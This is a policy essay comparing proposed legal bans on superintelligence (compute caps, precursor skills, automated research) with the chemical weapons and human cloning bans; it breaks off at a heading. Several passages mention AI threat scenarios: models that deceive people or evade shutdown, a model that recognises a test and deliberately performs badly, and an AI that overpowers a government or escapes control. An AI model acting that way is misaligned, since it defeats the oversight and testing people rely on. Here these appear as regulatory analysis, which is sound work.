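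Del Schlangen argued in Reason, a libertarian magazine, in November 2026 that the American bill would criminalise today's AI because of what future AI might do. He objected mainly to its separate ban on developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic". The bill defines this as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six.

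The first listed trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The sponsors themselves announced that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, another listed trait. Schlangen also cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI used in research. He accepts that it is debatable whether this is a great acceleration, but points out that the bill does not qualify "automate" in this way.

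Supporters can reply that the bill is meant to reach this far. When Casar introduced it, he said it would "immediately halt other dangerous AI capabilities", including AI that develops new AI in place of humans. Legislators often prohibit or restrict things, such as explosives, because of what people could do with them. On this view, Schlangen has correctly described a separate restriction on dangerous abilities, but has not shown that the definition of superintelligence is too broad.

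This is a good answer to the complaint that the bill punishes possible harm, but not to the complaint that it is unclear. Reading and arithmetic "could lead to" superintelligence, so the phrase avoids banning them only if courts treat the six listed traits as a complete list. Even then, the bill could cover many existing chatbots, which arguably have one of the traits reported by Roll Call, the capacity to deceive humans. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems, but it would need tighter wording to guarantee that the ban on these traits left ordinary systems alone. The sponsors could revise the wording in January 2027, when Sanders intends to revive the bill, according to TechRadar.

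### Testing for an effect before it happens

An effect-based definition, such as one covering any AI that could overthrow the government, is useful only if people can predict the effect from something safer to observe. A regulator who waited for the effect itself would be too late to prevent it.

Researchers can predict the danger of many things from small tests. A chemist can set off a gram of an explosive and calculate what a tonne would do, because the physics is well understood. Researchers have no comparable theory for predicting how a more capable AI would behave, or what it could achieve against a real state. They have to test separate skills instead, for example by letting a model attack a simulated network or try to persuade volunteers.

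The results of such tests are difficult to combine. Suppose that a takeover requires ten independent steps, and that a model succeeds at each step half the time. It would complete all ten about 0.1% of the time (0.5^10). If its success rate on each step rose to 90%, it would complete all ten about 35% of the time, more than 300 times as often. Real steps would not be independent, and a capable system could retry or find another route, so the true figure might be much higher. A model might also recognise the test and deliberately perform badly.

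Tests of this kind can show that a system is dangerous more convincingly than that it is safe. If a model repeatedly defeated expert defenders in realistic exercises, a court would have good evidence under clause 3. If the model lost, it might lack the ability, or the testers might not have brought it out.

The British draft partly avoids the problem, because a company could be guilty of trying to build a superintelligence before one existed. That offence is much less useful against a company that crosses the threshold by accident, because nobody may know where the threshold was until after training. For that case, legislators need a limit on something inspectors can measure earlier, such as the computing power used in training.

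## Limits set below superintelligence: computing power, capabilities and research

Every detailed proposal for a ban also restricts something well short of superintelligence that is easier to recognise. Miotti's 2023 treaty and the MIRI draft cap the computing power used to train a model, the American bill pauses training that uses more than a set amount of it, and the British draft bill targets dangerous skills. The MIRI draft and both bills also restrict some AI research.

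The safety margin is the distance between the legal limit and the point at which superintelligence becomes possible. Nobody knows where that point is, so nobody can measure the margin. Legislators who set a limit have to guess where the point is and decide how much harmless work to ban in case they are wrong. A court could then apply the limit without estimating the risk, but only because the legislators had already estimated it.

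### Thresholds for training compute

| Proposal | Operations | What happens above this amount |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti's treaty, 2023 | 10^21 | Developers must show that they follow safeguards |
| | 10^24 | Nobody may develop, possess or use the system |
| MIRI draft, 2025 | 10^22 | Inspectors must approve the training run |
| | 10^23 | Nobody may train an existing model further |
| | 10^24 | Nobody may start the training run |
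| American bill, 2026 | 10^25 | Development pauses, then needs federal permission |

GPT-4, trained with an estimated 2 × 10^25 operations, is above every limit in the table. Later models are often far above them. Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 operations for its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, and the research group Epoch AI estimated about 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't usually publish such figures.

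Miotti set his cap at 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of GPT-4's compute. His treaty also bans possession and use, so OpenAI would have had to withdraw GPT-4. Scher and colleagues chose the same cap but would let people keep running existing models, partly because developers have already released many of them for anyone to download. They count between 50 and 100 models above the cap by mid-2025.

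The American bill covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, and the head of the new AI department would adjust the figure every year, according to The Standard. The 2025 bill S. 2938 set its threshold for advanced AI ten times higher, at 10^26, according to Congress Docket. Even with the lower threshold, the American bill's pause would not apply to some strong models, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which was close to the state of the art in 2025 with about 4 × 10^24 operations, by MIRI's estimate. MIRI's treaty would ban training another model on that scale.

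ControlAI's British draft does not cap compute. It classes compute as an "ASI precursor resource", meaning a measurable input essential to some process that contributes to superintelligence. Suppliers that the home secretary designates would have to record who uses their computing power, how much and for what purpose. Any supplier that suspected a customer of breaking the law would have to report it. A company could therefore train a model with 10^27 operations in Britain, provided it committed none of the draft's offences.

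What a computing cap covers also depends on how the law counts operations. Miotti's treaty defines them as calculations on 32-bit numbers, but developers now do most of their training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which are faster to process. Read literally, his cap would miss most of a modern training run. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by counting either all operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

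The lowest proposed threshold is meant to leave hobbyists alone. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, the most that anyone could own without monitoring, would take about a week at full speed to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24.

### How better algorithms weaken a fixed limit

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g each year, training that once took k times the legal limit will fit within it after log(k) / log(g) years. A tenfold reduction, such as from 10^25 operations to 10^24, takes about 2.1 years if g is 3 and about 1.3 years if g is 6.

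Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of three each year. It comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who found that the computation needed in language modelling halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Their 95% confidence interval was 5 to 14 months, equivalent to a yearly reduction by a factor of between 5.3 and 1.8. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a later paper by Ho and others, used scores on many different tests and found somewhat higher rates.

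One way to see what this does to the thresholds is to ask when a training run at the legal limit could match a 2025 run of 5 × 10^26 operations:

| Limit | Shortfall in 2025 | At 1.8 times a year | At 3 times a year | At 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 (Miotti, MIRI) | 500-fold | 10.6 years | 5.7 years | 3.5 years |
| 10^25 (American bill of 2026) | 50-fold | 6.7 years | 3.6 years | 2.2 years |
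| 10^26 (American bill of 2025) | 5-fold | 2.7 years | 1.5 years | 0.9 years |

A limit ten times stricter adds only about two years at the middle rate. The largest models of 2025 were not superintelligent, so the margin would last longer than the table shows, but nobody knows how much longer.

These figures probably overstate how fast a cap would weaken. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the past improvement came from methods whose advantage grows with the size of the training run, and that small models improved far more slowly. If everybody had to stay below 10^24 operations, efficiency might therefore improve less than threefold a year. Developers could partly get around this by training a small model on a large model's answers, which passes on some of the large model's ability using little computing power.

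Averages also hide sudden jumps. According to an estimate cited by Scher and colleagues, the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, alone cut the computation required by a factor of 7.2. That equals nearly two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery could use up most of a tenfold margin before any regulator had time to respond.

Regulators could keep lowering the limit, and both treaty drafts allow for this. To offset threefold progress each year, the American department would have to cut its threshold by two-thirds annually, from 10^25 to about 1.1 × 10^24 after two years. A president who wanted faster development could appoint someone who left the threshold alone or raised it. Each cut would also bring smaller companies and universities under the law, and Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous if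 the trend continued. They think monitoring home computers would be wrong, which is one of their main reasons for restricting research as well.

### Computation after the main training run

Developers first train a model on an enormous body of text, then improve it with further training, called post-training, for instance by rewarding correct solutions to mathematical problems. A cap on the first stage alone would still let anyone improve thousands of existing models, so the MIRI draft counts any new training of these models as post-training and limits it to 10^23 operations.

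This is a severe limit by recent standards. DeepSeek made R1 by training its earlier model V3 further, and MIRI's rounded estimates for the two models differ by about 10^24 operations. The limit would probably have prohibited R1 even if V3 had already existed. However, the draft's articles do not explain how to count successive runs on the same model. A developer might split a prohibited run into a hundred small ones, each too small to be reported to inspectors. The negotiators would need to add a rule that counts such runs together.

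A model can also become more capable without further training if its users let it reason for longer or run many copies together. A model with 100 billion active parameters performs roughly 2 × 10^11 operations for each token it writes. A million copies writing a million tokens each would use about 2 × 10^23 operations, none of which would count towards a limit on training. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this trend could undermine their plan. They accept the risk because they judged in August 2025 that existing models were too weak to do much dangerous research.

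The American pause is stricter about existing models, since it bans companies from fine-tuning covered systems at all. But it doesn't seem to limit how much computing power people may use to run a model already on the market.

### Four precursor skills

The British draft tries to get closer to the danger itself. ControlAI lists four "precursor skills" that it treats as signs that a system is approaching superintelligence:

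- breaking into computer systems without permission;
- persuading or deceiving people into seriously harmful acts;
- obtaining enough money or credit to acquire things such as infrastructure and staff;
- designing or procuring dangerous technology, such as biological weapons or armed robots.

All of these capabilities would help an AI overpower a government. They count only if the system can use them without meaningful human direction. The home secretary could add others with Parliament's approval.

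Clause 7 treats any work designed to produce a "material improvement" in one of these skills as facilitating superintelligence. Suppose a security firm in Bristol trains a model to break into its clients' networks, with their consent, so that the clients can repair the weaknesses it finds. The model would learn to enter networks by itself, and could do so without anyone's consent. The firm would be deliberately improving a listed skill. Its good purpose would be no defence, and its engineers could in theory go to prison for life.

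An improvement is material if an expert would consider it a meaningful increase in the system's ability. The draft does not set a minimum level of ability that a system must reach before this test applies. If a start-up raised a small model's success rate on hacking exercises from 2% to 20%, an expert might well call that meaningful, even if foreign models already succeeded 90% of the time. Clause 8 would then presume that the start-up's work carried a substantial risk of developing superintelligence or facilitating its development.

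Such an improvement is almost worthless as evidence that superintelligence is near. The presumption makes more sense as a way of extending the offence, because the draft already defines deliberate improvement of these skills as facilitation. Someone who improves them by accident has therefore come close to doing what the draft forbids when done deliberately. Prosecutors would still have to show that the start-up behaved recklessly. Applying the presumption only above a minimum level of skill would spare small developers without weakening the law much.

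Developers would also have to take precautions against abilities that carry over into the four skills. Programming is one example, because someone who understands how software works is better at breaking it, and the same seems to be true of AI. Programming is also one of the main things people pay AI companies for. ControlAI's draft tries to prevent overreach by requiring the home secretary to explain to Parliament why the precautions are adequate and no stricter than the threat requires, and to review that explanation at least every six months.

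A limit on skills does not weaken as algorithms improve, since a model that can hack is dangerous however little computation went into it. But a company can't test for a skill until the model has it, while it can estimate compute before training starts. The British draft lets the home secretary issue an emergency direction when a skill is approaching a dangerous level, even if nobody has broken the law, but this would help only if somebody noticed in time.

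According to Sanders and Casar, the American bill would also have the new department supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as evading shutdown commands. Removing these abilities reliably may be difficult, because researchers have repeatedly recovered abilities that developers had trained a model to suppress.

### Automated AI research

If AI systems could improve AI by themselves, a limit on skills or computing power might not last long. The British draft therefore makes automated AI research a separate offence, with the same maximum penalties as developing superintelligence. ControlAI defines such research by its objective of enabling AI systems to carry out a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy".

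A system has material autonomy if it determines or materially influences the aims, designs or methods of the research, and no human has specified or approved these before each important stage. A programmer who asks an AI to write a function and specifies how it should work would clearly be within the law. Scher and colleagues noted in 2025 that some large technology companies already credited AI with writing a substantial share of their code, and much of that work was probably done this way.

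AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose programs and automatic tests select the best ones, is harder to classify. DeepMind announced in May 2025 that the system had found a way to reduce the training time of Gemini models by 1% and had proposed a change to a circuit in one of Google's AI chips. Both kinds of work are on the British list. Google's engineers chose the problems and wrote the tests, but the AI produced the designs and tried them without anyone approving each one first. AlphaEvolve had material autonomy if every round of proposals was an important stage, but the engineers' approval would have kept the project legal if the only important stage was the decision to use the result.

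A company could avoid this uncertainty by having an employee approve every plan the AI produced. The draft does not require the employee to read or understand the plan, so AI systems could do nearly all of the research while people only clicked "approve" a few times a day. This looks like an oversight, because the clause on precursor skills disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", while the clause on research has no such wording.

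The ban would also cover research intended to make AI safer. Scher and colleagues report that OpenAI once had a team whose goal was to automate alignment research, and that Anthropic's alignment scientists have made this a priority. Such work includes designing tests, reward systems and training methods for AI, all of which are on the British list. ControlAI may have intended this, since a system able to do alignment research could probably do other AI research as well. But the ban would remove one method that some researchers hope will eventually make superintelligence safe enough to build.

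Casar wants to stop AI that develops new AI "instead of humans", as Orlando Advocate quotes him. This suggests a simpler test than the British one, but leaves open how much of the work people would have to keep doing.

### Restricting what people may study and publish

The MIRI draft goes further and restricts AI research by people. Its Article VIII covers better methods for training general-purpose models, methods for training them outside monitored facilities, and improvements to AI chips and their manufacture. A technical office would classify each activity as controlled, meaning researchers could continue under supervision, or as prohibited. Governments would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research.

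Research on particular applications, such as diagnosing disease or discovering drugs, would remain legal if it did not advance general abilities. That boundary would be hard to enforce. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 mainly as a better way to translate between languages. An official reviewing a proposal for that work might reasonably have approved it as applied research, and so allowed one of the field's most important advances.

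In the United States, a ban on publishing would also face a constitutional challenge. Courts there are extremely reluctant to let the government stop a publication in advance. In 1979 a judge temporarily blocked the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the secrecy law the government had relied on was compatible with free speech.

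Cryptography is a closer comparison because, like AI research, it consists of mathematics and software. Scher and colleagues mention that American export rules treated it as a weapon until 1996. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged the controls, and in 1999 two of three appeals judges agreed with him that source code can be protected speech. The court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed the rules. Strong encryption is now standard in smartphones. The example shows that a government can restrict this kind of research for years, but it gives little reason to think the restriction would last for decades.

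Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They hope scientists might accept some limits voluntarily, as biologists did at the Asilomar conference in 1975, when they agreed to avoid certain experiments with recombinant DNA. The biologists expected to resume most of the work once they had better containment, whereas AI researchers would be giving up the central subject of their field, possibly for the rest of their careers.

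### Harmless work and accidental crossings

None of the 50 to 100 models above MIRI's limit in mid-2025 was a superintelligence. A rule that would have forbidden them all looks grossly excessive if judged by what those models did.

Supporters reply that a company could cross a narrower limit by accident. This is a strong argument against training runs that go well beyond anything tried before, but a weaker one against runs that repeat a familiar method at a familiar scale, because developers have already seen what those produce.

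Governments could allow companies to repeat known methods at known scales, and forbid larger runs and untested techniques. The MIRI draft does something like this below 10^24 operations, where inspectors would approve only techniques on an official list. Above that level, its technical body could grant exemptions. Extending the list to larger runs would allow a lot of useful work to continue. But it would also keep more people and equipment ready for a prohibited run, and inspectors would have to distinguish an old technique from a slightly improved one.

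The argument from accidents also applies to research, since nobody can withdraw a discovery after publishing it. A single paper could make every training limit too high. But officials can't tell in advance which paper that will be, so they would have to suppress many harmless ones to stop it. Someone who expects slow and visible progress could accept a narrow margin between the limits and superintelligence, with frequent revisions, while someone who fears a sudden jump would want the widest margin governments will tolerate.

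## Comparison with the ban on chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a conduct rule that nearly every state has accepted. It opened for signature in January 1993, took effect in April 1997 and had 193 parties in November 2026, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan have not joined. An inspectorate in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), checks that the parties comply. Miotti names the convention as one of the models for his 2023 treaty on AI.

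### What the convention forbids

Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention obliges every party "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, or to help anyone else do so. Parties must also destroy their existing weapons and production plants. There is no exception for self-defence, or for an attack that would harm only soldiers. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 was much weaker, because it banned only the use of gas and many states joined it while reserving the right to retaliate. The convention also requires parties to make the forbidden acts crimes under their own laws. In Britain the maximum sentence is life imprisonment, the same as in ControlAI's draft bill on superintelligence.

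Such a strict rule needs a careful definition, because many poisonous chemicals have ordinary uses. Article II, in the text the OPCW publishes, starts very broadly. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. All of them count as weapons unless somebody intends them for a permitted purpose and the types and quantities fit that purpose. This rule is called the general purpose criterion. The permitted purposes are:

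- industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful activities;
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons;
- military uses that don't depend on poisoning anyone, such as rocket fuel;
- law enforcement, including riot control.

A waterworks may store tonnes of chlorine to disinfect drinking water, but the same chlorine becomes a chemical weapon when an army puts it in a bomb. A laboratory may keep a few grams of sarin, a nerve agent, to test gas masks. If it kept several tonnes, the quantity would show that it had another purpose, even if its director denied it.

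The convention also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin and mustard gas, and a country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas that manufacturers also put in ink. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, which killed more soldiers in the First World War than any other gas and is now a raw material for plastics.

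The schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention determine which chemicals states must declare and open to inspection, but an unlisted chemical can still count as a chemical weapon. The Novichok nerve agents were not on the schedules when attackers used one in England in 2018. The parties added them the next year, but using them as weapons was already illegal.

### Declarations and inspections

A state has 30 days after joining to declare its weapons and production plants. Inspectors then monitor the destruction of the weapons and make routine visits to ordinary chemical factories, where they compare what they see with what the state declared. They completed their 3,000th industry inspection in August 2015, according to Diplomat Magazine (2015).

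Routine inspectors only visit declared sites, so a state can cheat by leaving a site off its declaration. To address this, the convention lets any party request a challenge inspection of any place in another party's territory. OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* describes the principle as "any time, anywhere", with no right of refusal. However, the OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of 41 states, can stop an abusive request within 12 hours by a three-quarters majority. The suspected state also gets at least 12 hours' notice and can cover up sensitive equipment unrelated to chemical weapons.

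No party to the Chemical Weapons Convention is known to have requested a challenge inspection. In the convention's early years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but never requested one. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, called the procedure "uncharted territory" 23 years after the treaty took effect. One likely reason is that an accuser may have to reveal its intelligence, and an inspection that found nothing would help the accused. The threat of an inspection may have deterred some chemical cheating, but nobody knows whether an actual inspection would work. This matters for AI because *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* lists challenge inspections among its methods for finding hidden chips.

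### The record since 1997

The parties declared 70,493 tonnes of the most dangerous category of chemical weapons and 1,811 tonnes of a less lethal one, according to NACWC, India's national authority for the convention. They also declared 97 production facilities, of which they destroyed 74 and converted 23 to peaceful use. The United States and Russia held nearly all the weapons, and both missed their original ten-year deadline, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes. The United States finished in July 2023, by which time the OPCW had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile.

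A country's declared stockpile may not include all its chemical weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 to ward off airstrikes after a chemical attack near Damascus, according to the Associated Press' *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Bashar al-Assad's government declared 26 sites and gave up the chemicals it had declared, but it kept other weapons. According to Greengarden, a helicopter dropped a gas cylinder on a residential building in Douma in April 2018, killing about 43 people.

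Two years later, the OPCW formally accused Syria of having used chemical weapons in 2017. It had never before brought that charge against a party, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. It gave Syria 90 days to declare the chemical weapons it still had. Syria did nothing, and the other parties suspended several of its rights in 2021. Daily Times' *Pressure mounts on Syria, Russia over chemical weapons* reported that Syria also refused one inspector a visa, so the OPCW would not send the team.

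Inspectors made little progress until rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) mentions more than 100 suspect locations beyond the 26 declared ones. In May 2026, its inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Syria counted 54 aerial bombs and 25 surface-to-surface munitions, according to Karabacak and Demir's *Syria says Assad-era chemical weapons remnants found* (2026). That August, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014, according to Ibrahim's *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (2026). The new government gave inspectors help that Assad never did, arranging 32 visits and handing over more than 60,000 pages of documents, according to its representative in UN News' *Syria*.

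Britain considers Russia the gravest threat to the convention. The Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, from November 2026, blames Russian operatives for the 2018 Novichok attack in England, which killed Dawn Sturgess, a bystander. It also mentions the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a Novichok-type agent in 2020, and says he was "highly likely" killed with another poison, epibatidine, in 2024. Russia denies responsibility for these poisonings. The OPCW had confirmed the destruction of all of Russia's declared weapons five months before the 2018 attack, so if Britain is right about that attack, Russia had kept or made a nerve agent it hadn't declared. Britain also accuses Russian forces in Ukraine of using riot control agents, which the convention forbids as a method of warfare.

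The convention has therefore removed tens of thousands of tonnes of weapons without stopping determined governments from keeping or making some.

### The biological weapons treaty and the Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. Much like the later chemical treaty, it permits biological agents in quantities suited to peaceful and protective work. But it has no inspectorate or routine inspections.

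The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its secret biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation where tens of thousands of people worked on plague, smallpox and other diseases. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

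Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials said that it would not catch cheaters and would put commercial and military secrets at risk. The Soviet and Syrian cases suggest that inspections are worth having even if they fail to stop a violation. Staff of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons had found gaps in Syria's declaration by 2014 and kept reporting them, so other governments at least knew not to trust it. There were no inspectors to give a similar warning about the Soviet biological weapons programme. Under a ban on superintelligence, a warning would be useful only if other states could act on it in time.

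### Whether a purpose test could define dangerous AI

The general purpose criterion is attractive for an AI treaty because it handles dual use and covers inventions nobody has thought of yet. An AI version might ban every system unless its developer intended it for a permitted purpose and its abilities were consistent with that purpose.

Nearly every AI company would pass the first half of this test. A company building a superintelligence to cure cancer has a peaceful purpose, and the main fear is that the system would act against that purpose. For chemicals, the owner's purpose is a good guide to the danger because sarin can leak but has no aims of its own. An AI might pursue goals its makers didn't intend, so an inspector learns much less about the danger from knowing what they wanted.

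The second half is more useful. A model for sorting invoices doesn't need to be able to break into computer networks, just as a laboratory testing gas masks doesn't need tonnes of sarin. An inspector could reasonably ask why the model had that skill. But the argument fails if the developer says it is building a general assistant, or a system for any kind of scientific research, because hardly any ability would then look excessive. A ban on superintelligence is also mainly about these general systems.

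Broad exceptions have caused disputes even under the chemical weapons ban. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than 120 hostages died. The convention allows toxic chemicals to be used for law enforcement, and its parties argued for years about whether that included such gases. In 2021 they voted that the exception does not cover spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system, as this gas did.

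Miotti's treaty has no exemption for peaceful purposes, and the British draft bill's only test is whether a developer meant to build a superintelligence, whatever the reason. These rules are better for AI than a copy of the chemical treaty's general purpose criterion. But they lack the exemption that made that treaty tolerable to industry, which lets a chemical company continue nearly all its business by showing that its purpose is peaceful.

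Drafters can still copy the way the convention combines a general ban with narrower lists. Both treaty drafts already do this by setting compute thresholds alongside a ban on superintelligence. The one-tonne limit on Schedule 1 chemicals is another useful model, because it applies even to a government with a good reason to want more.

### How far the precedent carries over

| Feature | Chemical weapons | Superintelligence |
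|---|---|---|
| Military value | Low against well-protected troops | Possibly decisive |
| Commercial value | None for the weapons themselves | Possibly enormous |
| Experience of the harm | Mass deaths in several wars | None |
| Visibility of production | Low, since a small plant can be enough | High for the largest training runs |
| Dual use | Many ingredients have peaceful uses | The finished system would have them too |
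| Capable actors | Many states and some terrorist groups | A few companies and states, for now |
| Damage from one violation | Up to thousands of deaths | Possibly human extinction |

Two of these comparisons favour a ban on superintelligence. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made its own sarin and killed more than a dozen people with it on the Tokyo subway in 1995, whereas no cult today could obtain and hide enough chips to train a frontier model. Scher and colleagues concede that bans "are not usually the best way to address dangerous technologies" but think superintelligence is dangerous enough to be an exception.

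Most of the other features count against the analogy. The usual objection is that governments gave up chemical weapons because they no longer wanted them. Nobody has similarly lost interest in superintelligence. The military historian Bret Devereaux has argued that modern armies have little use for gas because conventional weapons serve them better. The political scientist Richard Price considers this explanation incomplete because moral condemnation also made gas unacceptable. But the timing supports the objection, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1990, before the convention existed, to stop producing chemical weapons and to cut their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each.

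An advocate of a ban might argue that a superintelligence nobody can control would be useless to its owner. If states believed this, they would have a strong reason to give it up. But the British army kept using gas until the First World War ended, even after the wind blew some of its own chlorine back over its soldiers at the Battle of Loos in 1915. Its commanders thought they could manage the problem, and an AI company may think the same about superintelligence.

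The diplomats who negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention also had evidence of the harm these weapons cause. Gas killed about 90,000 people in the First World War, and Iraq killed thousands of Kurds with it at Halabja in 1988, less than five years before the convention opened for signature. Governments had tried to ban gas before anyone used it on a large scale. In a declaration agreed at The Hague in 1899, they promised not to use projectiles whose sole object was to spread poisonous gas. In 1915 the German army released chlorine from cylinders in the ground at Ypres, so Germany could argue that it had not fired a projectile. An effective treaty did not come into force until 1997. A ban on superintelligence would have to work before the first disaster, which the 1899 declaration failed to do, and would have to avoid a similar loophole.

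The most important difference is how much damage a single violation can do. Assad's government gassed its own citizens and hid weapons from inspectors, and the convention survived. In July 2026 the Executive Council voted to restore the rights of Syria's new government, according to Qatar Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (2026). This came too late for the people killed in Douma, but the rest of the world could wait for a better government and then destroy the remaining bombs. The OPCW can also survive a funding shortfall. It planned to pause operational activities on 1 December 2026 because members had not paid about a quarter of its budget, according to TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026). If an uncontrollable superintelligence escaped during such a pause, there might be no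 later government or inspectorate to repair the damage.

An AI treaty could survive some violations. A company that trained a model slightly over the MIRI draft's compute limit would break the treaty but probably do no harm. Inspectors could discover the violation months later, delete the model and punish the company, much as the OPCW deals with an undeclared stockpile. The chemical precedent therefore gives some support to limits set well below superintelligence, where governments would have time to correct a failure. But Syria's hidden bombs went undiscovered for more than 12 years after it joined the convention, so the precedent gives very little support to the idea that a treaty could tolerate even one violator who reaches superintelligence.

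## Comparison with bans on human reproductive cloning

Governments banned chemical weapons after armies had killed tens of thousands of people with them. They began to ban human reproductive cloning, which means producing a child with the same nuclear DNA as another person, before anyone had credibly reported an attempt. A ban on superintelligence would also have to come before the thing it prohibits, so cloning is the closer precedent in this respect. No human clone has been verified so far, but the laws may not be the main reason.

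### From Dolly to the United Nations

In February 1997 scientists at the Roslin Institute in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep. They had removed the nucleus from one sheep's egg, fused the egg with an udder cell from another sheep and implanted the embryo in a third. President Clinton soon called human cloning "morally unacceptable", as Pattinson and Kind (2017) recall in *Using a moot to develop students' understanding of human cloning*. Britain's fertility regulator announced that it would not license anyone to use cloning to treat patients.

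The Council of Europe opened its *Additional Protocol on the Prohibition of Cloning Human Beings* (1998) for signature less than a year after the announcement of Dolly the cloned sheep. The protocol forbids any intervention "seeking to create" a person genetically identical to another, living or dead, and allows no exceptions. Because it bans the act itself, a doctor could not defend cloning a person by showing that the procedure had become safe. The preamble refers to human cloning only as something that "may become a technical possibility". Laurance reported in The Independent that 19 countries signed at once. Britain did not, because it had not signed the convention to which the protocol belongs.

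National laws followed. Australia passed its *Prohibition of Human Cloning for Reproduction Act 2002*, and according to *Variations and voids*, Canada's 2004 law forbids creating a human clone as well as implanting one. Russia adopted a temporary ban in 2002, according to Vedomosti's *Генетическая копия* (2026). It lapsed after five years, and parliament did not restore it until 2010, a kind of gap that any fixed-term ban risks. A survey of 30 countries in 2004 found none that permitted reproductive cloning, but 13 either permitted cloning for other purposes or had not clearly banned it.

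The attempt at a worldwide treaty failed because of that difference. Almost every government opposed reproductive cloning, and in 2001 France and Germany proposed that the United Nations ban it alone. The United States, Costa Rica and dozens of other countries also wanted to ban cloning for research, in which scientists make a cloned embryo, take its stem cells and destroy it. Britain, Belgium and others refused to give up this research. In November 2003 the UN's legal committee voted by 80 to 79 to postpone the question.

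The General Assembly settled for a declaration, which UN News' *General Assembly approves declaration banning all forms of cloning* (2005) describes as non-binding. According to the United Nations, the Assembly adopted it on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. The declaration calls on states to prohibit all human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. "Inasmuch as" can mean "because" or "to the extent that", so a government that considered stem-cell research compatible with human dignity could allow it and still claim to comply.

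Governments could split over AI in the same way, agreeing not to build superintelligence but disagreeing about whether to restrict the research and training runs that lead to it. Supporters of the wider cloning ban made a practical argument much like MIRI's. The campaign group Human Genetics Alert argued in *HGA says Cloning Bill fails to block key loopholes* (2001) that anyone who wanted to clone a baby could use the techniques that researchers developed and published. However, many governments that wanted the wider ban also objected to destroying embryos, so they were unwilling to settle for a narrower one. AI campaigners mostly object to the research and training runs because they could lead to superintelligence, so they could accept a narrow treaty as a first step if they believed it would work without the wider restrictions.

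### What the United States has instead of a ban

The US House of Representatives voted in 2001 and 2003 to ban human cloning for any purpose, but the Senate passed neither bill, and there is still no federal criminal ban.

The FDA fills part of the gap. It announced in 1998 that anyone who wanted to clone a person would need its permission, and later said it would refuse because of the danger. This is a licensing system, so better safety data could in principle lead the agency to grant permission. Some lawyers doubt that its powers over drugs and biological products extend to cloning. California introduced a five-year ban in 1997 and later made it permanent, and several other states have bans. Congress refuses to fund research that creates or destroys human embryos, but this doesn't stop a private clinic from using its own money.

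### The British ruling of 2001

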